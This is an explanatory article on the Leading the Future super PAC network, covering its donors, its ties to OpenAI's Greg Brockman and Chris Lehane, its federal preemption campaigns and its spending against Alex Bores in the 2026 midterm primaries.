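# The Leading the Future Super PAC and OpenAI-Linked Political Spending

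## The launch of Leading the Future: backers, structure and stated aim

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of US political spending groups that backs candidates friendly to the artificial intelligence industry and opposes those who favour strict AI regulation. Its organisers registered the parent committee with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 15 August 2025 and announced it ten days later. Nearly all the money the parent committee had disclosed by spring 2026 came from four people: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

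The network combines two kinds of organisation, and one discloses far more about its donors than the other. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025). This uncoordinated spending is called an "independent expenditure". A super PAC must report its donors to the FEC.

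A 501(c)(4), named after a paragraph of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on issues and usually does not have to name its donors. Its advertisements may name a candidate and judge their record on AI. According to the news outlet NOTUS, if the advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file a yearly tax return giving the total it raised. Critics call such spending "dark money". *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter rules, traces the growth of both channels to *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on election spending.

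### The Fairshake model

LTF's founders had a recent success to copy in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund for the 2024 elections, used it to punish candidates who wanted tougher rules for the industry, and spent freely on allies and possible allies in both parties. The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) reports that Fairshake and its allied groups spent more than $130 million on congressional races; an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office gives $200 million for the 2024 elections as a whole.

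Two Democrats became the standard examples of how Fairshake's spending works. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. It is hard to prove that the money decided either race, but it hardly had to, because the spending influences other politicians who see it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, told The Washington Post: "Lawmakers just have to know there's US$100m waiting to fund attack ads". After that, he said, they worry about what happens if they speak up.

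LTF and Fairshake also share donors and staff. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, one of LTF's two leaders, had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and large Democratic donor, gave Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in anger in 2024, when it bought $12 million of advertisements for Brown's Republican opponent. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) notes that Conway was funding LTF a year later alongside the same Andreessen Horowitz founders. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, advised on setting up LTF.

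### A defeat in the Senate

In mid-2025, AI companies were worried about the states, whereas crypto firms had been fighting federal regulators. Several states had passed AI laws or were considering them, while Congress had passed no general AI law. The AI industry wanted federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and immigration package, with a clause that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported this moratorium. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

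LTF launched the following month. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk AI poses to human survival, called it a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. Kleinman is an opponent, and the fund's $100 million makes it look less desperate than he claimed. But the order of events suggests that the industry, having lost the vote, set out to change which lawmakers would vote next time.

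### The announcement

The press release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), introduced "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" with more than $100 million "already committed". It listed Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Conway, Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity as supporters. Lonsdale is a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the only AI developer on the list. OpenAI was not listed, although its president, Greg Brockman, was.

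The leadership is deliberately bipartisan. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican digital campaign firm, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto was press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo. The two planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio before going national in 2026, whereas Fairshake had concentrated on Congress.

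### The stated aim, and the practice

In the release, LTF said it would oppose any policy that would "stifle innovation", let China take the lead in AI or slow the spread of the technology's benefits. It also said it would oppose "those who support that agenda", which includes candidates. On its website, the group gave a longer-term goal of building a permanent political infrastructure for the industry.

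Moffatt and Vlasto's case for this begins with the "patchwork of regulation". A company that offers the same AI model nationwide may face different duties in each state, and if it builds one product to satisfy them all, the strictest state's rules in effect apply everywhere. Compliance costs money and slows release. The argument about China is that Chinese firms benefit when conflicting rules delay American ones. "If we don't have the right policies, we risk ceding the future of AI," wrote Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, adding that economic strength and national security would be lost with it. LTF's leaders also promise jobs and growth, and say they favour "sensible guardrails".

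A single national rulebook could protect the public better than fifty state regimes if the federal law were strong, but a weak law, or a bare ban on state rules like the 2025 moratorium, would remove protections and put little or nothing in their place. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. The press release named no specific guardrail that the group would accept, so it left the contents of the rulebook unclear.

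LTF's choices of whom to oppose and endorse suggest that it would support candidates who favoured regulating AI, provided they wanted the regulation to be federal. A person familiar with the group's development, speaking anonymously, told The Washington Post that it would concentrate on states whose bills seemed to slow AI development or to reflect the views of "doomers" (people who fear that advanced AI could threaten human survival). It would also target counties that restricted the building of AI infrastructure. Its first chosen opponent was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for developers of the most advanced models. But in May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It described its main goal as electing people in both parties who would support federal policy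 and prevent a state-by-state approach.

### From donor to advertisement

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its first filing with the FEC, shows where the super PAC's money came from and how it was spent from registration to the end of 2025.

1. **Donors pay the parent.** On 22 August 2025, three days before the announcement, an Andreessen Horowitz management company gave $25 million, which the filing attributes in equal halves to Andreessen and Horowitz. Perplexity gave $100,000 the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September.
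2. **The parent pays its affiliates.** On 15 December LTF sent $5 million to Think Big, its super PAC for Democratic races, and $5 million to American Mission, its super PAC for Republican ones. It sent each another $5 million on 24 February 2026, by the dates in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.
3. **The affiliates buy advertising.** Think Big ran an online advertisement in Utah saying that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican whom LTF supports, as a "MAGA warrior". Both examples come from Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

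The parent committee reported no independent expenditures in 2025, and Transformer's tracker still showed none in early June 2026. By then its affiliates had put $23.5 million into dozens of races, according to a count of federal filings by the research group OpenSecrets, cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The arrangement lets one pool of money fund opposite appeals to opposite electorates under different names. It also adds a step to tracing the donors, since a voter who looks up Think Big finds LTF as its main donor and must then look up LTF to find the Brockmans and the a16z founders. Even then, the voter cannot match a donor to a particular advertisement, because the gifts are mixed in one account.

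Some donors bypassed LTF and gave directly to its affiliates. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. The network also has a state-level committee, American Mission Florida, which received $3 million from LTF in the first quarter of 2026, according to filings reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

### Build American AI and the preemption campaign

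The network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to disclose its donors. LTF's filing lists one payment to it in 2025, $500,000 on 9 October, though a sentence in the NOTUS report could be misread as putting the sum at $5 million. How much other donors gave it directly is unknown. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) introduced the group to the public on 29 October and reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the plans, that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring.

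LTF's first large campaign coincided with a second attempt to preempt state AI laws. On 17 November 2025, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering attaching a preemption measure to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed the idea on social media the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). On 24 November, LTF launched a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a national AI policy that would override state laws. "There is broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach," said Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, in a CNBC report reproduced in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

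Congress again declined to pass a preemption law. Trump signed an executive order in December calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but legislators were still circulating drafts of a law in June 2026, and according to WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, passing one would require compromise between the parties. Build American AI then turned to data centres. In August 2026 it announced a campaign to support them, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and a new super PAC called Building the Future. It had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

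### How much money there was

Published totals for the network range from about $50 million to $200 million. Most of the disagreement comes from mixing commitments, which donors have promised, with receipts, which have arrived and appear in a filing. The distinction matters in practice because Greg Brockman later refused to give more.

The highest figure comes from The New York Times, which reported on 26 August 2025 that new pro-AI super PACs had received pledges of up to $200 million. That sum probably covers more than LTF, since Meta announced its own California super PAC the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives the lowest figure, based on January 2026 filings.

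| Total | Source and date | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | LTF press release, August 2025 (Georgia CEO) | Initial funding "committed" | Commitments |
| Up to $200 million | The New York Times, August 2025 | Pledges to more than one super PAC | Commitments |
| $125 million | The network's own figure, January 2026 (NOTUS) | Super PACs and non-profits, second half of 2025 | "Raised"; filings confirm well under half |
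| $50.8 million | FEC filings, January 2026 (Bloomberg Government) | Super PACs only, to 31 December 2025 | Receipts |
| Over $140 million | The network's own figure, April 2026 (Axios) | All affiliated groups "to date" | "Raised"; filings confirm a little over half |

LTF's $50.1 million in contributions and the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale's company add up to $50.85 million, which is consistent with the $50.8 million figure. The $125 million figure is harder to verify. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, but the super PACs' filings account for $49.6 million of that, which leaves about $20 million in groups that do not report to the FEC. If the network had received the full $125 million, it must also have spent about $55 million in its first four and a half months, and the super PACs account for less than $2 million of that spending. Either the non-profit groups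 spent very heavily without public disclosure or, as seems more likely, the amount "raised" included pledges.

By 31 March 2026 LTF, the parent super PAC, had received $75.5 million, including another $25 million from the a16z side. The tracker Citation Needed lists $80.8 million for the three super PACs together, but that counts $5 million twice, once when LTF received it and again when Think Big did. The only evidence for the rest of the $140 million is the network's own statements, though Build American AI's reported $50 million makes the claim more believable. LTF had received $25.1 million on the day of the announcement, so the claim now circulating that $140 million came in at the launch cannot be right.

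### An irritated White House

LTF and the Trump administration wanted much the same policies. The Wall Street Journal had reported at the launch that the group would mostly align with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto. But on 24 October 2025, NBC News reported that the new super PAC had irked the White House, with a headline quoting the words "slap in the face". The White House was probably annoyed because a fund built partly on Republican-friendly money had hired Schumer's former press secretary and promised to help elect Democrats in a year when control of Congress was at stake.

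LTF soon had a rival in Innovation Council Action, a non-profit backed by Sacks that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and base its spending on those scores. But Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that the group had not spent money on the fierce 2026 primaries, on which LTF had by then spent more than $22 million.

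## OpenAI's connection: Greg Brockman's donations and Chris Lehane's advice

LTF's launch announcement did not list OpenAI as a supporter, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised a large part of the money, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had helped plan the group. Some critics therefore treat LTF as OpenAI's own super PAC. OpenAI says that Brockman gave as a private citizen and that the company has no part in LTF's activities. Filings settle most of the dispute about money, but the disputes about Lehane's advice and who had a say in LTF's decisions rest on interviews, text messages and denials.

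### The Brockmans' money

LTF said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The first $25 million arrived in September 2025. In February 2026 the group told The New York Times that the rest would follow in the first quarter, but nothing came in that quarter or the next, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

The couple's share of LTF's receipts shrank as a result. Their $25 million was half of what the parent super PAC raised in 2025. By 31 March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had given a second $25 million and the Brockmans had not, so the couple's share of the total fell to a third and the a16z founders' rose to two-thirds. If influence over the group follows money, a16z had gained influence at the Brockmans' expense. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026)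 reports that LTF still had more than $51 million on hand in April.

Brockman gave another $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). This was about a quarter of the $102 million the super PAC raised in the second half of the year. Gizmodo credits the gift to Brockman and his wife jointly. Together with the LTF money, it brings the couple's 2025 giving to $50 million, which is easy to confuse with their full pledge to LTF, also $50 million.

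Brockman explains his donations in terms of AI more than party politics. In a late December 2025 post on X, quoted by Business Insider (2026), he wrote that the government needed to work closely with the people building AI to develop it responsibly and keep the country competitive. In a February 2026 interview with WIRED, which Gizmodo summarised, he came across as an apolitical founder who wanted to encourage government support for AI while the technology was getting bad press. "Getting that right and making that benefit everyone, that's the most important thing," he said. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, suggested a more self-interested motive: OpenAI would gain from the lighter regulation that the Trump administration had promised, and large donors may hope for access. Brockman could sincerely believe his stated reasons and still benefit from lighter regulation or access.

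Brockman's explanation makes it harder to distinguish private giving from company giving. The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI has said that he made both gifts in a personal capacity, but his stated reason for giving was the technology he develops at OpenAI.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, posted on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee, and it promised to be open about any change. The parent committee's filing for 2025 supports the claim about donations with respect to LTF. The post did not mention gifts to 501(c)(4) non-profits, and the dispute over company money later centred on one of those.

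### Lehane's advice

Chris Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and later helped Airbnb fight local housing rules. He then set up Fairshake, according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile based on interviews with 18 people. He sits on the board of Coinbase, a crypto exchange that was a major Fairshake donor. Coinbase's Emilie Choi told Lapowsky that Lehane had helped the industry "flip DC on its head". He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took over its global policy work that August, while Fairshake's election campaign was still running.

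Nobody disputes that Lehane was consulted about LTF, but how much he contributed is less clear. The Washington Times' topic page *Leading the Future* mentions talks between Lehane and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz before the launch, but its text comes from Wikipedia, so it adds little independent support. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* names Lehane as one of the people who advised on creating the parent super PAC, its two partisan affiliates and Build American AI.

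Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Josh Vlasto to run LTF with Zac Moffatt. This is plausible because Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied it when asked, but that is weak evidence, since organisations decline to answer questions for many reasons. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, goes further and calls LTF "the brainchild of Chris Lehane". Its press release cites no document or witness, only Lehane and Vlasto's shared history at Fairshake.

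In May 2026, Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way", that he was "not involved" with LTF, and that he wanted to leave it independent. The same month, he told WP Intelligence, a Washington Post service, that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". An OpenAI spokesperson later repeated that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and was not currently involved.

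These statements cover the launch and the spring of 2026, but not the months between. In early 2026 Lapowsky cited a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC. The present tense suggests that he kept advising it after the launch. He may have stopped by May, in which case both accounts are true, but "consulted at the start" would omit his later advice.

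OpenAI's June post did not name Lehane. It said employees were free to donate to political organisations or advise them, and that they spoke for themselves when they did. That rule is reasonable for an engineer who volunteers on a campaign, but Lehane's job is OpenAI's political strategy on AI regulation, and he was advising a new political group on the same subject. Apart from OpenAI's description of it, there seems to be little reason to consider his advice personal.

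### Who had a say in LTF's decisions

In the June post, OpenAI said it did not direct LTF's activities or have "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group spoke for it or represented its views.

A month earlier, on 3 May, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI had given a different account, telling Transformer by text message that four separate entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When the reporter later asked how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work, Leamer replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran LTF, which funded his group.

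Jesse Hunt, LTF's spokesperson, said that neither LTF nor any of its affiliated super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups had ever received funding from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Earlier in the month, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that the company had given no funding "or any support" to LTF or Build American AI.

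Leamer may have written "OpenAI" where he meant Brockman. LTF pays for Build American AI, and the Brockmans gave half of what LTF received in 2025, so someone inside the network could easily use the company's name for its president's money. If so, there was no secret corporate donation. OpenAI may instead have paid the non-profit directly. Build American AI would not have had to disclose such a gift, so outsiders cannot rule it out. But it would mean that two spokespeople had made false statements, and Leamer's texts are the only evidence for it.

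Even on the innocent reading, OpenAI's denial is too broad. The Brockmans had provided half the money in the account from which LTF paid $500,000 to Build American AI, so their money helped fund the non-profit even if they never donated to it directly. If Lehane advised on creating Build American AI, as Transformer reports, then a senior OpenAI executive was involved with it at least once.

Leamer's remark that funders "have a say" is harder to explain as a slip. It is consistent with Hunt's statement if donors tell Moffatt and Vlasto, who then decide, what they want. That would be ordinary and legal, because super PACs are barred from coordinating with candidates' campaigns, not with donors. Leamer was also describing conversations between the funders and LTF's leaders that he may not have been part of.

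Brockman's own statements suggest that he had limited influence. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan summarises, so either he had no veto or he did not use it. In June, he told OpenAI staff that he had "been thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He may have meant that he hoped to change LTF's direction, or only to limit the damage to OpenAI.

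### LTF changes its position on state laws

In the spring and early summer of 2026, LTF's network began to support the kind of state laws it had set out to stop. Transformer noted that OpenAI had supported such laws first.

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It suggested that SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's safety law, SB 53, could together set the standard for a federal law, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism". Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, when the bill had already passed. LTF endorsed the RAISE Act, although it had spent millions against Alex Bores, the law's sponsor.

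The order of events fits the idea that LTF was following OpenAI, as does the position of its other main backer, Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has long argued against state AI laws, and another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. LTF's network sided with OpenAI on both laws, against a group that its largest donors' firm supports. LTF also had a financial reason to keep Brockman happy, since it was still waiting for his second $25 million. But Transformer reports no request from OpenAI to LTF, and LTF could have copied OpenAI's position without being told to.

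There are at least three other explanations:

- **The RAISE Act had changed.** Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it before signing it in December 2025, and the result was much closer to California's SB 53. Lehane praised her at the time for having "harmoniz[ed]" the two laws, as Lapowsky reports. The law that LTF endorsed in 2026 was therefore not the bill that Bores had sponsored.
- **Similar state laws suit the industry.** If New York, California and Illinois have nearly the same rules, most of the "patchwork" problem goes away, and Congress has a ready model that the companies already follow.
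- **The public had turned against AI.** Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes a dramatic souring on AI and data centres. Some Republican candidates broke with Trump to call for stricter rules, and links to LTF became a liability for candidates. Sledge, too, attributes the AI super PACs' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

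Backlash probably explains more than the other two, because it would have pushed OpenAI and LTF in the same direction without either following the other. The timing fits imperfectly, though, because much of the evidence for LTF's bad reputation dates from later, including a September 2026 open letter in which about 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders to refuse its money. A general backlash also does not explain why LTF's network chose the same state laws as OpenAI within weeks. Public opinion may well have made it useful for the network to endorse some laws, and the network may then have followed OpenAI in choosing which ones.

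LTF also gave up very little by making the change. It endorsed the bill only after it had passed, too late to help pass it, and the network kept spending on candidates who opposed strict AI regulation. If OpenAI did have influence here, it affected LTF's statements more than its spending.

By September OpenAI had moved further towards supporting regulation. Lehane said it was backing two bipartisan bills that would require AI developers to undergo independent audits. But the company's interests still matched the network's on data centres. Yildirim cites an Axios report that OpenAI was among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on data-centre standards and prevent bans on construction.

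### The dispute inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers and its policy team had clashed before LTF existed. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and a group of employees signed an open letter supporting it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, had told staff they could sign. Some colleagues were shocked that October when The New Yorker published a profile of Lehane that described Fairshake's methods. One former employee told Lapowsky they remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?"

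Brockman's gift to LTF revived the quarrel. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. By May 2026, some of them were taking their concerns about LTF and OpenAI's own lobbying to Lehane's department. An anonymous employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting that month to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC.

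The June post was at least partly an answer to them. Kwon gave employees a preview of it on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. Some staff welcomed the post publicly. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about LTF. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said employees could now show the post to congressional staff. Jain's comment suggests that people in Congress had assumed LTF's views were OpenAI's, which was a problem for anyone at the company who wanted stronger safety laws.

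The post said that groups campaigning on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing". Within days, Build American AI admitted that a contractor had run anonymous accounts on its behalf. On 11 June, Brockman told staff on Slack, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," and added that it had become a distraction. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

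He did not announce this publicly. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. The New York Times revealed the message on 30 September, almost four months after Brockman sent it. The Brockmans and LTF declined to comment to the paper.

Accounts of why Brockman stopped differ mainly in how much credit they give the staff. According to the headline of Lovely's article, employees forced him to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC that employees had donated to, credited pressure from inside and outside the company, though it has an interest in presenting the reversal as a victory for its side. Yildirim puts more weight on public anger, which had made any company with ties to LTF a target.

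Brockman's words support the first account, because he described harm to "people here". But the second payment was due by the end of March, and he had missed that date before the May meeting and the June messages. Either earlier complaints had made him hesitate, or he had another reason to withhold the money, such as the disagreements with LTF's spending that he mentioned in May. Staff pressure in May and June probably then led him to decide not to pay, though the words "at this time" left him free to change his mind.

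A few days after the Times story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed political spending in an interview for the launch of Politico's technology newsletter, *Decoded*. In Huxiu's condensed Chinese version, *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he says that pouring money into politics will not make the public feel better about AI and that many people in the industry are not listening. He also says that he no longer gives money to any political candidate. In the headline of InoSMI's Russian translation, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he says that the spending is clearly not working.

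*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as an admission that the industry's election campaign had failed. At least in the Chinese version, Altman was making a narrower point about whether the public trusted AI. A super PAC can win a race while making its industry less popular. He made the criticism after OpenAI's president had put $25 million into LTF, and only a month before the midterm elections.

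## What the money did: the Alex Bores primary and the 2026 midterms

LTF spent $8.16 million trying to keep Alex Bores out of Congress, more than it spent on any other candidate in the 2026 elections. Bores narrowly lost the primary, but the man who beat him had co-sponsored the same AI safety law. In the general election, LTF spent much less, mostly on safe seats, and its side lost the race where it spent the most.

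### The RAISE Act and its sponsor

Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, once worked as an engineer at the data company Palantir. In 2025 he was running for New York's 12th District, a solidly Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. He was also the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign.

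The bill applied only to the largest AI companies. According to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), they would have to publish safety protocols for serious misuse of their technology. Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move* reports that they would also have to follow their safety plans and disclose critical incidents, and could face civil penalties of up to $30 million. The rewritten version that Hochul signed in December cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

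Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that he learned by phone on 16 November 2025 that an AI super PAC had picked him as its main enemy and would spend "millions" against him. Moffatt and Vlasto announced the plan the next day, saying he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI. Three weeks later, by Bores's account, the group raised its pledge to at least $10 million. It spent almost $2 million less than that.

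Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's election spending, thought the super PACs spent so much on one House seat mainly to send a message to other candidates. She told Michigan Public that a junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. Bores suited that purpose because many people regarded his bill as the most far-reaching in the country. LTF may also have meant the message for Hochul, since it made its threat while she was deciding whether to sign the bill.

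### What the advertisements attacked

Before the first advertisements appeared, Bores predicted that they would have little to do with AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Think Big's advertisements instead attacked his years at Palantir and the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work. The attack was awkward for a network backed by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, but it suited a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

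Both AI networks also mostly avoided AI in their ads elsewhere. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* lists immigration, Donald Trump and health care as their usual subjects. In Texas, LTF's ad for the Republican Chris Gober came closest to the topic by mentioning technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

Polling helps explain why. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an NBC News poll from March in which 57% of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. An advertisement that attacked Bores for regulating AI could easily have won him votes. But few voters put AI first. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen faster than any other. The ads' choice of subject also limits what the result can show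 about voters' views on AI regulation, because a voter who turned against Bores over Palantir was not voting against regulation.

Bores talked about AI constantly and used LTF's announcement to raise money. According to Common Dreams, he told reporters that the industry was "telling on" itself if it feared regulation by someone who understood its business. The campaign against him brought him national headlines, interviews and endorsements that a state legislator would not normally get. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Bores's rival Micah Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was secretly working with Bores.

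### Spending on both sides

Bores's supporters outspent LTF. How much they spent is less certain, with published figures running from $13 million to $19 million.

Estimates of how much Public First, the rival network that favours AI safeguards, spent on the race range from about $13 million to $19 million. Sledge, writing for The Intercept, found that LTF and Public First together spent $21.3 million. Subtracting LTF's $8.16 million leaves $13.1 million for Public First. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also gives "roughly $13 million", but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million, and Rogelberg gives $19 million.

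The $19 million includes spending by groups outside Public First. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) attributes nearly that sum to three AI-focused committees. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* shows that Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC and two outside groups, the Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, bought advertisements for Bores in June. Cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back.

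The difference between $13 million and $15 million is harder to explain. Stan may have included some of the allied groups' money. Repeated entries in the filings may also have inflated the higher figure. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported six digital purchases of exactly $294,142 each between 15 and 17 June, and if some were duplicate reports of one purchase, a tracker that counted them all would overstate the total. The lower figure seems more reliable because Sledge worked from filings four months after the vote and his numbers agree with NOTUS's.

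A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, also spent $10 million supporting Lasher, for reasons unrelated to AI. With LTF's spending on attacks, the total spent for Lasher or against Bores was about $18 million, roughly as much as the three AI groups spent on Bores's side.

### Whether the money decided the result

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second with 35%, just over 4,000 votes behind, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Bores would have won if a little more than 2,000 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. The $8.16 million of advertising against him could have made that difference, but so could many other factors.

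Lasher had strong advantages of his own. He had worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all endorsed him. Rogelberg reports that he was expected to win, although an Emerson College poll in May had showed him tied with Bores.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, argues that LTF helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF got involved, and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes" of a seat. But Encode is on Bores's side of the argument, and an unknown candidate's numbers often rise once a campaign begins. Polls from the middle of the race don't settle the question either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that a poll Public First shared in March had Bores at 20%, a point ahead of Lasher,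 while LTF's own poll got a very different result.

People disagree partly because they are judging two different decisions, LTF's choice to target Bores and its choice to keep running attack advertisements against him. Targeting him helped make him famous as the AI industry's enemy and gave Public First a reason to spend $13 million or more on his behalf, so he probably did better than he would have if LTF had stayed away. But once he was famous, each additional attack advertisement may well have lost him votes, so he may have done worse than if LTF had named him and then spent nothing. Neither comparison can be tested, so these remain judgements.

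Lasher's win did little for LTF's policy aims. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. LTF later endorsed the amended RAISE Act.

The race was an ambiguous warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that LTF wanted to show that anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First wanted to show that such a person could count on help. A legislator could draw both lessons from New York, because Bores lost but became nationally known and attracted more money than his attackers spent. On the same day in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a primary for the state Senate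 after months of criticising AI super PACs and defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. His win, though only one state race, is some evidence that LTF had not frightened every politician.

### The other primaries

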